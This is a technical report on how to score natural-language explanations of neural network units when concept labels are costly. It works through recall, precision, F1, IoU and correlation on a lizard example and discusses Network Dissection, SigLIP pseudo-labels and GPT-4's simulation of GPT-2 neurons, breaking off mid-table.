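# Choosing metrics for explanations of model internals when concept labels are expensive

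## What has to be labelled, and what each score needs

An explanation of a unit is a short text that names what makes one small part of a neural network activate. "Fires on lizards" is an explanation for part of an image classifier, and "legal clauses" could be one for part of a language model. In the field of mechanistic interpretability, researchers write these texts, or have programs write them, to find out what the parts of a trained network do. An explanation can be wrong or only partly right, so researchers score it by comparing the inputs on which the unit activates with the inputs that contain the concept it names.

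This comparison needs activations and concept labels, and the labels are much more expensive. Running the network gives the activations, but a person or another model has to judge the inputs one by one to label where the concept is present. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give this expense as one of the main reasons why studies with human raters have measured only recall, which depends on a small part of the data.

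### Units, explanations and probing datasets

A unit is any part of a network that gives one number per input. It can be a single neuron, a channel of an image network, a direction in activation space (a fixed weighted sum of many neurons), or a feature of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a second network trained to split a layer's activations into many features, few of them active at a time. SAEs became popular because individual neurons are often polysemantic, meaning one neuron activates on several unrelated things and no short text describes it well. Oikarinen and colleagues leave out larger components such as attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between positions in a text.

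Early methods explained a unit by picking the best match from a fixed list of concepts. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, describe the newer practice, in which a language model reads the text fragments that activate a unit most strongly and writes a free-form description of what they share. The description can name nearly anything (one of their examples is "references to the 1980s"), so nobody can prepare the labels in advance.

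The probing dataset is the set of inputs on which researchers compare the unit with its explanation. It may be the model's own training or validation data, or a collection built for the purpose. It should not overlap with the inputs that produced the explanation, since an explanation tends to look better on the inputs it was fitted to. The choice of dataset can also change the result. Bolukbasi and colleagues found in 2021 that some neurons of the language model BERT looked interpretable on one dataset and seemed to do something quite different on another.

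Researchers must also decide what counts as one input. Many vision studies use the whole image, but some use each pixel. Studies of language models often use each token (a word or piece of a word), which multiplies the number of judgements needed.

Once these choices are fixed, an evaluation needs only two lists of equal length, the unit's activations on the inputs and the concept labels for those inputs. A label is usually 1 where the concept is present and 0 where it is absent, but it can also be a fraction, such as the share of raters who saw the concept. A score is a function of the two lists. Oikarinen and colleagues showed that evaluations from 19 earlier studies nearly all fit this form, though they look very different. One exception is comparing the text of an explanation with a reference text. This requires no labels on inputs, but it assumes that one correct description exists,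 which is doubtful for polysemantic units.

All of this concerns what activates a unit. To find out whether the unit has a causal effect on the model's output, we need other tests, such as changing its activation directly and checking whether the output changes.

### Why labels cost more than activations

A forward pass is a single run of the network on one input, and it gives the activations of all neurons at once. After running 50,000 images through the network, a researcher has every neuron's activation on each image. The last block of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, has 2,048 neurons, and recording all of them takes no more passes than recording one.

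Labels can be reused only where two explanations name the same concept. If each of the 2,048 neurons is explained by its own concept, labelling all 50,000 inputs for every concept takes 2,048 × 50,000 judgements, a little over 100 million. Another explanation method that proposes different concepts for the same neurons would require 100 million more.

Complete labelling by paid raters soon becomes unaffordable. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that complete labels for one neuron and one explanation cost about $600. Cost is still a problem when a large language model replaces the raters, so studies that use one have often scored explanations on a small subset of inputs.

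### Five scores on one example

Suppose a unit with the explanation "lizards" is active on 100 images in a probing dataset of 50,000, the size of the ImageNet validation set. Lizards appear in 300 images, including 90 of the 100 on which the unit is active.

| | Lizard | No lizard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit active | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Unit not active | 210 | 49,690 | 49,900 |
| Total | 300 | 49,700 | 50,000 |

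N is the number of inputs, A is the number that activate the unit, C is the number that contain the concept, and B is the number that do both. In this example, the activation rate, A/N, is 0.2% and the concept rate, C/N, is 0.6%.

Recall is the share of active inputs that contain the concept:

Recall = B / A = 90 / 100 = 0.90

Precision is the share of inputs containing the concept that activate the unit:

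Precision = B / C = 90 / 300 = 0.30

So the explanation accounts for nearly everything that activates the unit, but most lizards don't activate it. The unit may respond only to green lizards, or to lizards on branches. Recall alone would not show this, and it would be even higher for an explanation that is far too broad. For example, "a photograph" is true of all 50,000 images, so its recall is 1.00, but its precision is 0.002. Precision has the opposite weakness, because an explanation that names one narrow kind of lizard can reach 1.00 and miss most of what activates the unit. Oikarinen and colleagues based two sanity tests for scores on these errors, explanations that are too broad or too narrow, and most of the scores they examined failed at least one test.

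F1 combines the two numbers as their harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × Recall × Precision / (Recall + Precision) = 2B / (A + C) = 180 / 400 = 0.45

Intersection over union, or IoU, divides the inputs that have both the concept and the activation by the inputs that have either:

IoU = B / (A + C − B) = 90 / 310 = 0.29

F1 and IoU always rank a set of explanations in the same order, because F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), which rises whenever IoU rises. Choosing between them changes only the size of the score. For "a photograph", F1 falls to 0.004.

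All four of these scores treat the unit as either active or not, so someone has to choose a threshold. One common rule counts a fixed top share of activations as active, for instance the top 5%. For SAE features and for neurons in language models, researchers often count any activation above zero as active. A different threshold gives a different A and usually a different B.

Pearson correlation avoids the cut-off. With aᵢ for the activation on input i, cᵢ for its concept label, μ for a mean and σ for a standard deviation, it is

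Correlation = Σ (aᵢ − μ(a)) × (cᵢ − μ(c)) / (N × σ(a) × σ(c))

where the sum runs over all inputs in the probing dataset. Each input adds to the sum when activation and label are both above their means or both below, and subtracts from it when they disagree. Strong activations count for more than weak ones. The lizard table does not contain activation strengths, but if every activation were simply 0 or 1, the correlation would be 0.52. For a rare concept and a rarely active unit, this on-off version lies close to the square root of recall times precision, so it too falls when either of them is low.

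The literature also uses other scores. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which activity and label agree. Here it exceeds 0.99, because 49,690 images have neither a lizard nor an activation. The mean activation difference is the average activation on inputs with the concept minus the average on inputs without it. Cosine similarity is Pearson correlation without subtracting the means, and Spearman correlation is Pearson correlation on ranks. AUC is the chance that a randomly drawn active input has a higher concept label than a randomly drawn inactive one, with ties counting half. AUPRC summarises the trade-off between precision and recall as the threshold on graded concept labels changes.

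### Two papers can mean opposite things by "precision"

The definitions above treat the explanation as the predictor and the unit's activity as the truth. If the explanation is "lizard", someone who knows only that an image shows a lizard predicts that the unit will be active, and the scores measure how well such predictions match the unit's actual activity. Oikarinen and colleagues call this the simulation framing, and this report uses it throughout.

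One can also treat the unit as a classifier of the concept, with the labels as the truth and the unit's activity as the prediction. The counts in the table stay the same, but the 10 active images without a lizard change from false negatives to false positives, and the 210 inactive images with a lizard change from false positives to false negatives. Precision and recall therefore swap values, giving the lizard unit a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.30.

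Both usages are current. Zhou and colleagues (2015) had raters look at highly activating images and called the resulting score precision, but it is recall under the present convention. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, match SAE features to human annotations of images. They treat the annotations as the truth and choose features with a variant of F1 that favours precision over recall, because an SAE may split one concept over several features. "Striped belly", for example, might become one feature for stripes and another for bellies. They therefore look for a small group of features that together cover the concept, so no single feature has to cover much of it. Their precision is the share of a feature's active images that contain the concept, which is recall here.

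In their survey, Feldhus and Kopf use "purity" to mean that a description covers only things the feature responds to, and "coverage" to mean that it covers everything the feature responds to. These correspond to precision and recall in the simulation framing. F1, IoU and correlation are the same in either framing, so a reader can compare them across papers without checking which framing each paper uses. Precision and recall swap between the framings, so it is safer to check the denominator than to rely on the name.

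### Which inputs need labels

Recall needs few labels because its denominator contains only inputs that the researcher can already identify. The activation list shows which 100 images activate the unit, and labelling those gives B. The other 49,900 images do not affect the result. The number of labels needed depends on the cut-off for activity. If the top 5% of activations counted as active, there would be 2,500 images to label, though labelling a random sample of them would give a fair estimate.

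Computing precision requires knowing which 300 images contain lizards. The 100 labels already collected identify only 90 of them, all active images. A researcher who took these for the only lizards in the dataset would report a precision of 1.00. The other 210 are scattered among 49,900 inactive images, about one in every 238, so finding them all means labelling every image.

A little algebra shows exactly what is missing:

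Precision = Recall × activation rate / concept rate = 0.90 × 0.002 / 0.006 = 0.30

The activation rate needs no labels, and recall needs 100. Only the concept rate remains unknown, and F1 and IoU could also be calculated if it were known. If the activations are graded, correlation depends on both the concept rate and the average activation over all inputs that contain the concept, including lizards that activate the unit only faintly.

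Labelling only a uniform random sample of images saves labels but works badly for rare concepts. A sample of 100 images has a 55% chance of containing no lizards, in which case neither precision nor correlation can be computed. A sample of 1,000 would contain about six lizards, and the estimate of precision would depend on whether one, two or three of them activate the unit. Oikarinen and colleagues ran into this problem in their crowdsourced study, since most concepts are rare in a probing dataset.

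| Score | Value in the example | Inputs that need labels | Labels for direct measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.90 | Those that activate the unit | 100 |
| Precision | 0.30 | Those that contain the concept, after a search for them | 50,000 |
| F1 | 0.45 | Those that activate the unit and those that contain the concept | 50,000 |
| IoU | 0.29 | The same as for F1 | 50,000 |
| Correlation | 0.52 with on-off activations | All | 50,000 |

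The gap between 100 and 50,000 labels matters more because recall is not even a rough stand-in for the other scores. The same 100 labels would have given a recall of 0.90 whether lizards appeared in 90 images or in 9,000, but precision would have been 1.00 with 90 images and 0.01 with 9,000.

### Where the labels come from

Existing datasets are the cheapest source of labels, because somebody has already paid for the annotation. Many studies of vision models have used Broden, a collection of images with concept labels down to the pixel, and Klotz and colleagues also use existing attribute annotations. Text datasets include CEBaB and sets of beer and hotel reviews labelled by aspect. These datasets can only be used to score concepts that the annotators listed. If "lizards" is not on the list, nobody can score it, and a method that must choose from the list will pick a poor substitute. Oikarinen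 and colleagues suspect that this is why methods built on Broden did rather badly on late layers of ImageNet models, where describing neurons requires concepts such as animal species. Free-form descriptions from a language model match such lists even less well.

Good annotations can also mislead. If lizards in a dataset mostly sit on rocks, a unit for rocks will match the lizard labels. Klotz and colleagues point out that a feature can match an attribute through co-occurrence or background cues without encoding it. To check for this, they made pairs of images that differ in exactly one attribute, such as a bird with a solid belly and the same bird with a striped one, and tested whether the matched features changed in the expected direction. The same problem can affect any score that compares activations with labels, wherever the labels come from.

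Crowd workers can judge concepts that no dataset contains, but they are expensive and make mistakes. Oikarinen and colleagues measured an error rate of roughly 13% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, even though they had chosen unambiguous concepts for the test. That rate is tolerable for measuring recall but not for the other scores. Suppose each of the 50,000 images gets a label from one worker, and workers err at random 13% of the time. They would label about 261 of the 300 lizard images correctly, but they would also label about 6,460 images without a lizard as having one. Measured recall would drop from 0.90 to about 0.80, which is still usable, but measured precision would drop from 0.30 to 0.01 and F1 from 0.45 to 0.02. Even a 1% error rate would produce more false lizard labels than correct ones.

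Using several raters per image reduces noise but multiplies the labelling cost. It does not supply expertise the raters lack, so a crowdsourced evaluation may favour simple explanations over ones that take specialist knowledge to judge. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues), the later version of the same paper, describes existing crowdsourcing pipelines as noisy, costly and mostly confined to the inputs with the highest activations.

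Language models and vision-language models can produce labels in bulk, called pseudo-labels because no person has judged them. A vision-language model such as CLIP or SigLIP can estimate how well a phrase fits an image, and a language model can estimate how strongly a unit with a given explanation should activate on a word. These estimates cost far less than a crowd, at least with the smaller models, but the score then depends on the labelling model as well as the model being explained. Feldhus and Kopf object that adding another opaque language model makes it hard to tell whether a high score reflects a good description or the scoring model's own skill at matching patterns. Paulo and Belrose (2026) make a related complaint in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*. They argue that measuring an SAE feature by a model's predictions from an explanation confuses the feature's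 interpretability with the quality of the explanation and of the scoring. A low score might mean an incoherent feature, a clumsy description of a coherent one, or a scorer that failed to use a good description. Rare concepts are a problem here too. If fewer than 1% of images contain lizards, a model that wrongly sees lizards in 1% of images will produce more false positives than there are real lizard images.

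Generating inputs avoids the search for rare concepts. A researcher can measure precision directly by generating 100 pictures of lizards, labelling them all 1, and counting how many activate the unit, provided the pictures do show lizards. For scores that also need inputs without the concept, researchers usually add ordinary images from a dataset and label them all 0, even though some contain the concept. In the example with 50,000 images, 300 real lizards would be labelled as non-lizards, three times the number of generated lizards labelled correctly. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues observe that studies with generated inputs have therefore mostly used scores that hardly react to missing labels, such as the mean activation difference. This insensitivity also biases those scores towards explanations that are too specific, because the labels for a concept that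 covers only a fraction of what activates the unit look like correct labels with some missing.

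## Network Dissection: a dataset labelled once, and raters shown only the strongest activations

Labels cost less per explanation when many explanations share them. Network Dissection, perhaps the first automated method for writing text explanations of neurons in vision models, relies entirely on such sharing. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) gathered all their concept labels in advance, in a dataset called Broden, and compared every neuron with every concept in it. Explaining a new neuron requires no new labels, but the explanation has to come from Broden's list of concepts.

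### The Broden dataset

Broden (the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset) has about 60,000 images, according to *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020). The images come from five collections that other researchers had already annotated. Most annotations mark the pixels that show a concept, but scene and texture labels apply to a whole image.

| Category | Source of the labels | Concepts | Average images per concept |
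|---|---|---|---|
| Object | ADE and Pascal-Context | 584 | 491 |
| Scene | ADE | 468 | 38 |
| Part | ADE and Pascal-Part | 234 | 854 |
| Texture | Describable Textures Dataset | 47 | 140 |
| Material | OpenSurfaces | 32 | 1,703 |
| Colour | Generated by a program | 11 | 59,250 |

Bau and colleagues report a total of 1,197 concepts, but the counts for each category add up to 1,376, probably because some words occur in more than one category.

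To combine the collections into Broden, Network Dissection merged synonyms, ignored positions such as "left" and "top", and kept only concepts with at least 10 images. One pixel can have several labels. For example, a pixel labelled "left front cat leg" in Pascal-Part counts in Broden as "cat", as "leg" and, if it is dark enough, as "black". A program assigned the colour labels, so not every label in Broden came from a person.

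### From an activation map to an IoU

Network Dissection works on convolutional networks, in which each unit applies the same filter across the whole image. Each unit therefore produces a grid of activations per image, called an activation map, which Network Dissection compares with the concept pixel by pixel.

The method first collects a unit's maps on all Broden images and sets a threshold that only 0.5% of all locations exceed. It then enlarges each map to the resolution of the annotation and marks every pixel at or above the threshold as active. With M(x) for the active pixels of image x and L(x) for the pixels that contain the concept, the score is

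IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

The sums include only images with at least one label from the concept's category. An image from the materials collection may have no part labels, so a missing leg label doesn't mean the image has no legs. This rule doesn't help where annotators labelled some objects in an image but had no label for the one in question.

Network Dissection labels each unit with the concept that has the highest IoU, and counts the unit as a detector of that concept if the IoU is above 0.04. It measures how interpretable a layer is by counting the distinct concepts its units detect.

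An IoU cut-off of 0.04 is low. It corresponds to an F1 of 0.077, so if the active area and the concept are equally large, fewer than 8% of the active pixels need to lie inside the concept. The cut-off is low partly because the activation rate is fixed at 0.5% of pixels. If a concept covers a larger share c of all pixels, the IoU cannot exceed 0.005 / c, even if every active pixel lies inside the concept. The eleven colours divide all pixels among them, so an average colour covers about 9%, and no unit can score more than about 0.055 on it. A concept that covers 12.5% of the pixels or more cannot pass the cut-off. Choosing the best match therefore favours concepts about as large as the unit's active area.

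On their project page, Bau and colleagues show selected units from three networks with IoUs between 0.058 and 0.293, equivalent to F1 scores of 0.11 to 0.45. They found that changing the cut-off changed the number of detectors in every network but left the ranking of the networks stable. Researchers still use the original cut-off. For example, *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) applies it to directions in the image classifier ResNet-18 and reports 407 interpretable detectors for 269 concepts.

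### What the fixed cost buys

At the crowdsourcing price quoted earlier, about $600 for one concept on 50,000 images, labelling 1,197 concepts would cost about $720,000, and the labels would apply only to whole images. Bau and colleagues had to merge existing annotations, and after that each further unit required only computing time. Oikarinen and colleagues report that explaining all 2,048 neurons in the last block of ResNet-50 takes about an hour on one graphics processor.

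Because the Broden dataset was labelled only once, Bau and colleagues could run experiments that would have been hard to run with raters. One tested whether interpretable concepts belong to individual units or whether any direction in activation space would do as well. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier that they had trained to recognise scenes. Each new unit was a weighted sum of the old ones. The rest of the network could undo the rotation exactly, so the layer was just as useful for classification. But the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and partial rotations gave smaller drops. In this layer, single units matched Broden's concepts far more often than random directions did.

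Every rotation creates 256 new units. A study with raters would have needed new judgements for each, whereas Broden's existing labels could be used to score them all. Bau and colleagues also used the same labels to follow one network through 2.4 million training steps and to compare several architectures.

### Concepts outside the list

Bau and colleagues acknowledged that units for concepts missing from Broden will score badly. The method's label also sometimes differed from the one people gave. For one AlexNet unit, annotators wrote "horizontal lines", while Network Dissection's label was "crosswalk". For another, annotators saw windows, while the method's label was the texture "chequered".

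The probing images must also come from datasets with pixel-level masks, as *CoSy* (2024), a paper on evaluating neuron explanations with generated images, points out. Much of the annotation may go unused for a given network. According to *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), only about a quarter of the dataset's concepts matched any unit.

The limit matters most in late layers of networks trained on ImageNet. Oikarinen and colleagues compared explanation methods on such layers in ResNet-50 and in ViT-B-16, a vision transformer. They scored explanations by the correlation between a neuron's activations and pseudo-labels from the vision-language model SigLIP.

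| Method | Where its concepts come from | ResNet-50 | ViT-B-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | One concept from a fixed annotated list | 0.124 | 0.034 |
| Compositional Explanations | Up to three Broden concepts joined by AND, OR and NOT | 0.140 | 0.047 |
| INVERT | One ImageNet class or group of classes | 0.187 | 0.134 |
| CLIP-Dissect | One concept, with no annotated data | 0.190 | 0.185 |
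| Linear Explanations | One concept, with SigLIP pseudo-labels | 0.241 | 0.297 |

Logical combinations of Broden concepts did little better than single ones. INVERT did clearly better with a single concept. It also depends on human labels, but its labels name the animals and objects that the network learned to recognise. These results fit Oikarinen and colleagues' suspicion that the problem is Broden's list of concepts.

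The comparison is too harsh on Network Dissection, at least for the vision transformer. Its neurons have one activation per image, so Oikarinen and colleagues copied that number to every location to imitate an activation map, which is not how the method was meant to work. They also note that Broden is better suited to earlier layers and to networks trained on scenes. Their table cites a 2020 version of Network Dissection in which a model supplies the masks, but that version also has a closed list of concepts. Human raters never checked the result, because only the five best methods in this automated comparison went on to the crowdsourced study. The evidence against the Broden list therefore depends on how good SigLIP's labels are.

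### Raters and the strongest activations

People can judge explanations that are not on any list of concepts, and researchers were already asking them to before Broden existed. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014), which appeared at a conference in 2015, is the source of the score called precision. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw the 60 images that activated a unit most strongly, cropped to the regions responsible. They named the common theme, marked the images that did not fit it, and assigned the theme to one of six types, from simple colours to whole scenes. To catch careless work, the researchers added three images that clearly did not belong and accepted only answers that marked all three.

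The score was the share of images that fitted the theme. If a worker marked 12 of the 60 as misfits, it would be

48 / 60 = 0.80

This is recall with a very strict threshold. Zhou and colleagues searched about 200,000 images for each unit's strongest activations, and 60 images are 0.03% of that pool. Around 60% of the units in each layer scored above 0.75. The workers wrote each description while looking at the same images that were then used to test it, which makes a high score easier to reach.

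For Network Dissection's own human check, Bau and colleagues showed raters 15 images with the most strongly activating patches highlighted, and asked them to answer yes or no to whether a phrase described most of the patches. According to *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of the paper, the human-written phrases used for comparison came from the earlier study, in which three raters described each unit. The researchers used the most common phrase, or the one its writer was most confident about if the three disagreed, and did not tell the new raters which phrases came from people.

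In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of Network Dissection's labels and 91% of the human phrases. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. The test favoured the human phrases because it included only units whose human phrase had passed one round of rating. People had also written those phrases to describe the top images, while Network Dissection had chosen its labels by IoU over the whole dataset.

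Giving one yes-or-no answer about 15 image patches takes a rater very little effort, but it measures recall only roughly. An explanation that fits 9 of the 15 patches has a recall of 0.60 and one that fits all 15 has a recall of 1.00, yet both describe "most" of them. The percentage of yes votes is the share of raters who thought the explanation described most of the patches, not the share of patches it fits.

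Oikarinen and Weng used the same kind of check for CLIP-Dissect in 2023. Raters in such studies see the images that most activate a unit, along with one or more descriptions, and judge how well each description matches the set. Oikarinen and colleagues later classified this check and the one for Network Dissection as a slight variant of recall. Both checks estimate how likely the concept is to be present when the unit is highly active. The IoU in Network Dissection also counts pixels where the concept is present but the unit is inactive, so the human check tested only part of what the automatic score measures.

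### Models in place of annotators

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, kept the IoU but replaced Broden's annotations with a segmentation model, a network that predicts for each pixel whether a given concept is present, so they could use images that nobody had annotated. Among the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, they found matches for 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours, again with a cut-off of 4%. One unit matched airplanes with an IoU of 9.0%, although the classifier had learned from scene labels alone. The segmentation model can mark only the concepts it has learned, so the list of concepts was still fixed. Its mistakes also affect the IoU, which now measures agreement with the model's masks.

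CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, to label neurons without an annotated list of concepts. It compares a neuron's activations with CLIP's scores for a set of candidate words and picks the best match. Adding a word to the set requires no labelling. The method takes about five minutes for the 2,048 ResNet-50 neurons.

SigLIP, a later model of the same type, can label images for evaluating explanations as well as for writing them. It has to encode each probing image once, which took Oikarinen and colleagues about 20 minutes on one graphics processor for their whole dataset. Scoring a new phrase then requires encoding only the phrase. Like Broden, the encoded images can be reused for all later explanations, but they allow any phrase to be scored. The drawbacks are that the labels apply to whole images and come from a model.

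Oikarinen and Weng built Linear Explanations on these labels in 2024. The method describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, for instance "3 × dog + 2 × cat", which suits neurons that respond to several things with different strengths. To test an explanation, they predicted the neuron's activation on each image from the pseudo-labels:

Predicted activation = Σ weight of concept j × SigLIP label for concept j

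If SigLIP gives an image 0.9 for "dog" and 0.1 for "cat", the prediction is 3 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.1 = 2.9. The score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual activations, across 10,000 test images in the later comparison. Researchers call this procedure simulation. It first appeared in work on language models.

The full explanations reached average correlations of 0.377 on ResNet-50 and 0.349 on ViT-B-16, compared with 0.241 and 0.297 for a single concept. They used about 4.7 concepts per neuron on ResNet-50 and 1.8 on ViT-B-16. Some of their lead over other methods may come from using SigLIP for both fitting and scoring, because an explanation can fit SigLIP's mistakes and a score based on SigLIP will then reward them. A single-concept version fitted to ImageNet's human labels scored lower, at 0.179 on ResNet-50 and 0.270 on ViT-B-16, but on ViT-B-16 it still beat every other method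 in the comparison. Linear Explanations also came first in the crowdsourced study.

### How often the pseudo-labels are wrong

Oikarinen and colleagues used AUC to measure SigLIP's accuracy on the ImageNet classes and groups of classes that best matched the 2,048 ResNet-50 neurons. AUC here is the chance that SigLIP scores a random image with the concept higher than a random image without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

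The AUC was above 0.99 for 1,059 neurons (about half). It was below 0.8 for 426 neurons (about a fifth), and below 0.6 for 217 of those. For those 217, SigLIP's labels contain almost no information about the concept, so a low correlation would not show that the explanation is wrong. Some of the apparent errors may be due to ImageNet's labels, some of which are wrong or ambiguous.

Even with a high AUC, a rare concept can have many false positives. A single ImageNet class has 50 of the 50,000 images in the validation set. At an AUC of 0.99, an image that contains the concept ranks, on average, below 1% of the 49,950 images that do not, or about 500 images. A cut-off low enough to include most of the 50 correct images could let in several times as many wrong ones. Correlation uses the graded scores instead of a cut-off, so the damage depends on how high SigLIP scores those wrong images. In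 the crowdsourced study, Oikarinen and colleagues reported that the error of SigLIP alone was only about 15% higher than that of their method with human raters.

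## GPT-4 simulating GPT-2's neurons: a correlation computed on a small, skewed sample

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, May 2023) introduced simulation. GPT-4 wrote and scored explanations for all 307,200 neurons in the MLP layers of GPT-2 XL, an older language model with 1.5 billion parameters. (MLP layers process each token separately, between the attention layers.) The researchers had no annotated dataset like Broden, so GPT-4 also supplied the concept labels. Each neuron had its own free-form explanation, so GPT-4 had to label text afresh for each one.

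### Explain, simulate, correlate

According to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023), Bills and colleagues ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts through GPT-2 XL and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron, they gave GPT-4 the five excerpts with the strongest activations, listing each token with its activation, and GPT-4 wrote a short explanation. The course notes *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) instead report 50,000 excerpts, with the top 20 used for explanations.

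In the second step, GPT-4 acts as the simulator. It sees the explanation and some new text but no activations, and predicts how strongly the neuron activates on each token, as a whole number from 0 to 10. GPT-4 gives a probability to each of the eleven numbers, and the simulated activation is their weighted average:

Simulated activation = Σ k × P(k), for k from 0 to 10

For example, the explanation might be "words about lizards" and the token "gecko". If GPT-4 assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to activations of 0, 8 and 10, the simulated activation is the expected value, 7.0, which is a graded pseudo-label for that token.

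The score is the Pearson correlation between simulated and real activations. According to *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026), OpenAI's code pools the tokens from all of a neuron's excerpts and computes one correlation over them. Pearson correlation ignores scale, so it doesn't matter that predictions run from 0 to 10 while real activations may run from 0 to 3.

Bills and colleagues also had a more demanding score. They replaced the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones inside GPT-2 and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed:

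Ablation score = 1 − (change with simulated activations) / (change with the neuron's mean activation)

A score of 1 means the simulated activations left the output unchanged, and 0 means they did no better than a constant. This test was expensive to run, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation. Atkinson and Feucht report that they found it a reasonable proxy.

### A budget of 640 tokens

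To score each neuron, the simulator labelled 640 tokens, in ten excerpts of 64. Five excerpts had very strong activations and five were chosen at random. The full set of 60,000 excerpts has 3.84 million tokens, so the simulator labelled about one token in 6,000 for each neuron. Across all 307,200 neurons this still adds up to 197 million simulated tokens, compared with about 1.2 trillion if it had labelled everything.

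Ten random excerpts would have taken the same amount of simulation and given an unbiased sample, but random text rarely activates a sparse unit. If a unit is active on one token in 10,000 and its activations are spread evenly through the text, 640 random tokens have a 94% chance of containing none of them. The real activations are then all zero, and a correlation with a constant is undefined. Atkinson and Feucht describe this rarity as the main difficulty with scoring on random text. Top-and-random sampling, which mixes strongly activating excerpts with random ones, ensures that every neuron has some activations to predict.

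Bills and colleagues also mention polysemanticity, which leaves many neurons without a good short explanation. Top-and-random scores let them test their method as if that problem had already been solved, for example by a better choice of units.

### Typical scores and costs

Most scores were low. Chen sampled 400 neurons from OpenAI's published data and found an average of 0.160, and Atkinson and Feucht give an average of 0.147 for layer 10. OpenAI reported in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a shorter post about the same work, that just over 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. It described these explanations as accounting for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior", which is a narrower claim than accounting for most of its behaviour. Lee and colleagues found that the 1,000 neurons with the highest scores were mostly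 in the first few layers.

Scores also changed when researchers repeated the procedure. Lee and colleagues picked neurons that had scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's data, had GPT-4 explain them again with the original prompt, and used GPT-3.5 as the simulator. The new average was 0.228. The weaker simulator probably explains part of the drop, and OpenAI's explanations had also gone through extra rounds of revision. But some of the neurons had probably scored above 0.35 by chance, because a score based on ten excerpts is noisy.

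OpenAI calls the procedure "quite compute intensive" in its post but doesn't give a price. Lee and colleagues spent $80 per 1,000 neurons to simulate and score five explanations per neuron with GPT-3.5, or 1.6 cents per explanation. At that price, one explanation for every neuron in GPT-2 XL would cost about $4,900. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated in 2024 that earlier methods would cost around $200,000 for 1.5 million SAE features, or about 13 cents per feature.

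### How the mix pushes a correlation towards recall

In the lizard example, the unit is active on 100 of the 50,000 images, and 300 of the images contain lizards. Oikarinen and colleagues tested a form of top-and-random sampling that uses 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 random inputs. For this unit, the top 0.2% is the 100 active images. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example draws the random inputs from the other 49,900.

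On average, 22.5 of the 25 active images will show lizards. Only 0.1 of the 25 inactive ones will, because just 210 of the 49,900 inactive images in the full dataset show lizards. If activations are either on or off, these average counts give a correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.52 over the full dataset.

The sample has lost nearly all information about precision. If the random half contains no lizards, which happens 90% of the time, a little algebra gives

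Top-and-random correlation = √(Recall / (2 − Recall))

This depends on recall alone.

A score like this can prefer the worse of two explanations. Suppose 1,200 of the images contain reptiles, including 95 of the 100 active ones:

| | "Lizards" | "Reptiles" |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Precision | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Correlation on all 50,000 images | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Top-and-random correlation, from average counts | 0.90 | 0.93 |

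The explanation "lizards" is clearly better on the full dataset, but "reptiles" scores slightly higher on the top-and-random sample. More than half of such samples would contain no examples of reptiles on which the neuron is inactive, which are the examples that would count against "reptiles".

The bias is milder when the simulator labels every token, as in Bills and colleagues' method. Even an excerpt that activates a neuron strongly has many tokens on which the neuron doesn't activate, so an explanation that predicts activations on too many tokens will score lower. But the sample rarely shows the same word in other contexts. Suppose a neuron activates on "bank" only in texts about finance. Its top excerpts will all be about finance, and five random excerpts will hardly ever mention a river bank, so the explanation "the word bank" will score about as well as the correct one.

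In their list of contributions, Bills and colleagues credit Leo Gao with first noticing that explanations were overly broad. Later in 2023, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* reported fairly low F1 scores even for explanations with very high simulation scores. Top-and-random correlation later failed Oikarinen and colleagues' test for overly broad explanations.

### Weighting the sample back

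Oikarinen and colleagues point out that researchers can oversample strong activations safely if they correct for it afterwards. The correction gives each labelled input a weight equal to the number of inputs it stands for:

Weight = inputs in the group / inputs labelled from the group

Each of the 25 top images gets a weight of 100 / 25 = 4, and each of the 25 others gets 49,900 / 25 = 1,996. The weights add up to 50,000. To compute the correlation, one multiplies every term in the sums by its weight, including those in the means and standard deviations.

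On average this recovers the original table. The 22.5 active lizards count as 22.5 × 4 = 90, and the 0.105 inactive lizards count as 0.105 × 1,996 = 210. But no real sample contains 0.105 lizards. It contains none, or one, or very occasionally two, and each of them adds 1,996 to the estimated number of lizard images. If the active half gives exactly its average, the possible results are:

| Lizards among the 25 inactive images | Chance | Estimated lizard images | Precision | Correlation |
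|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
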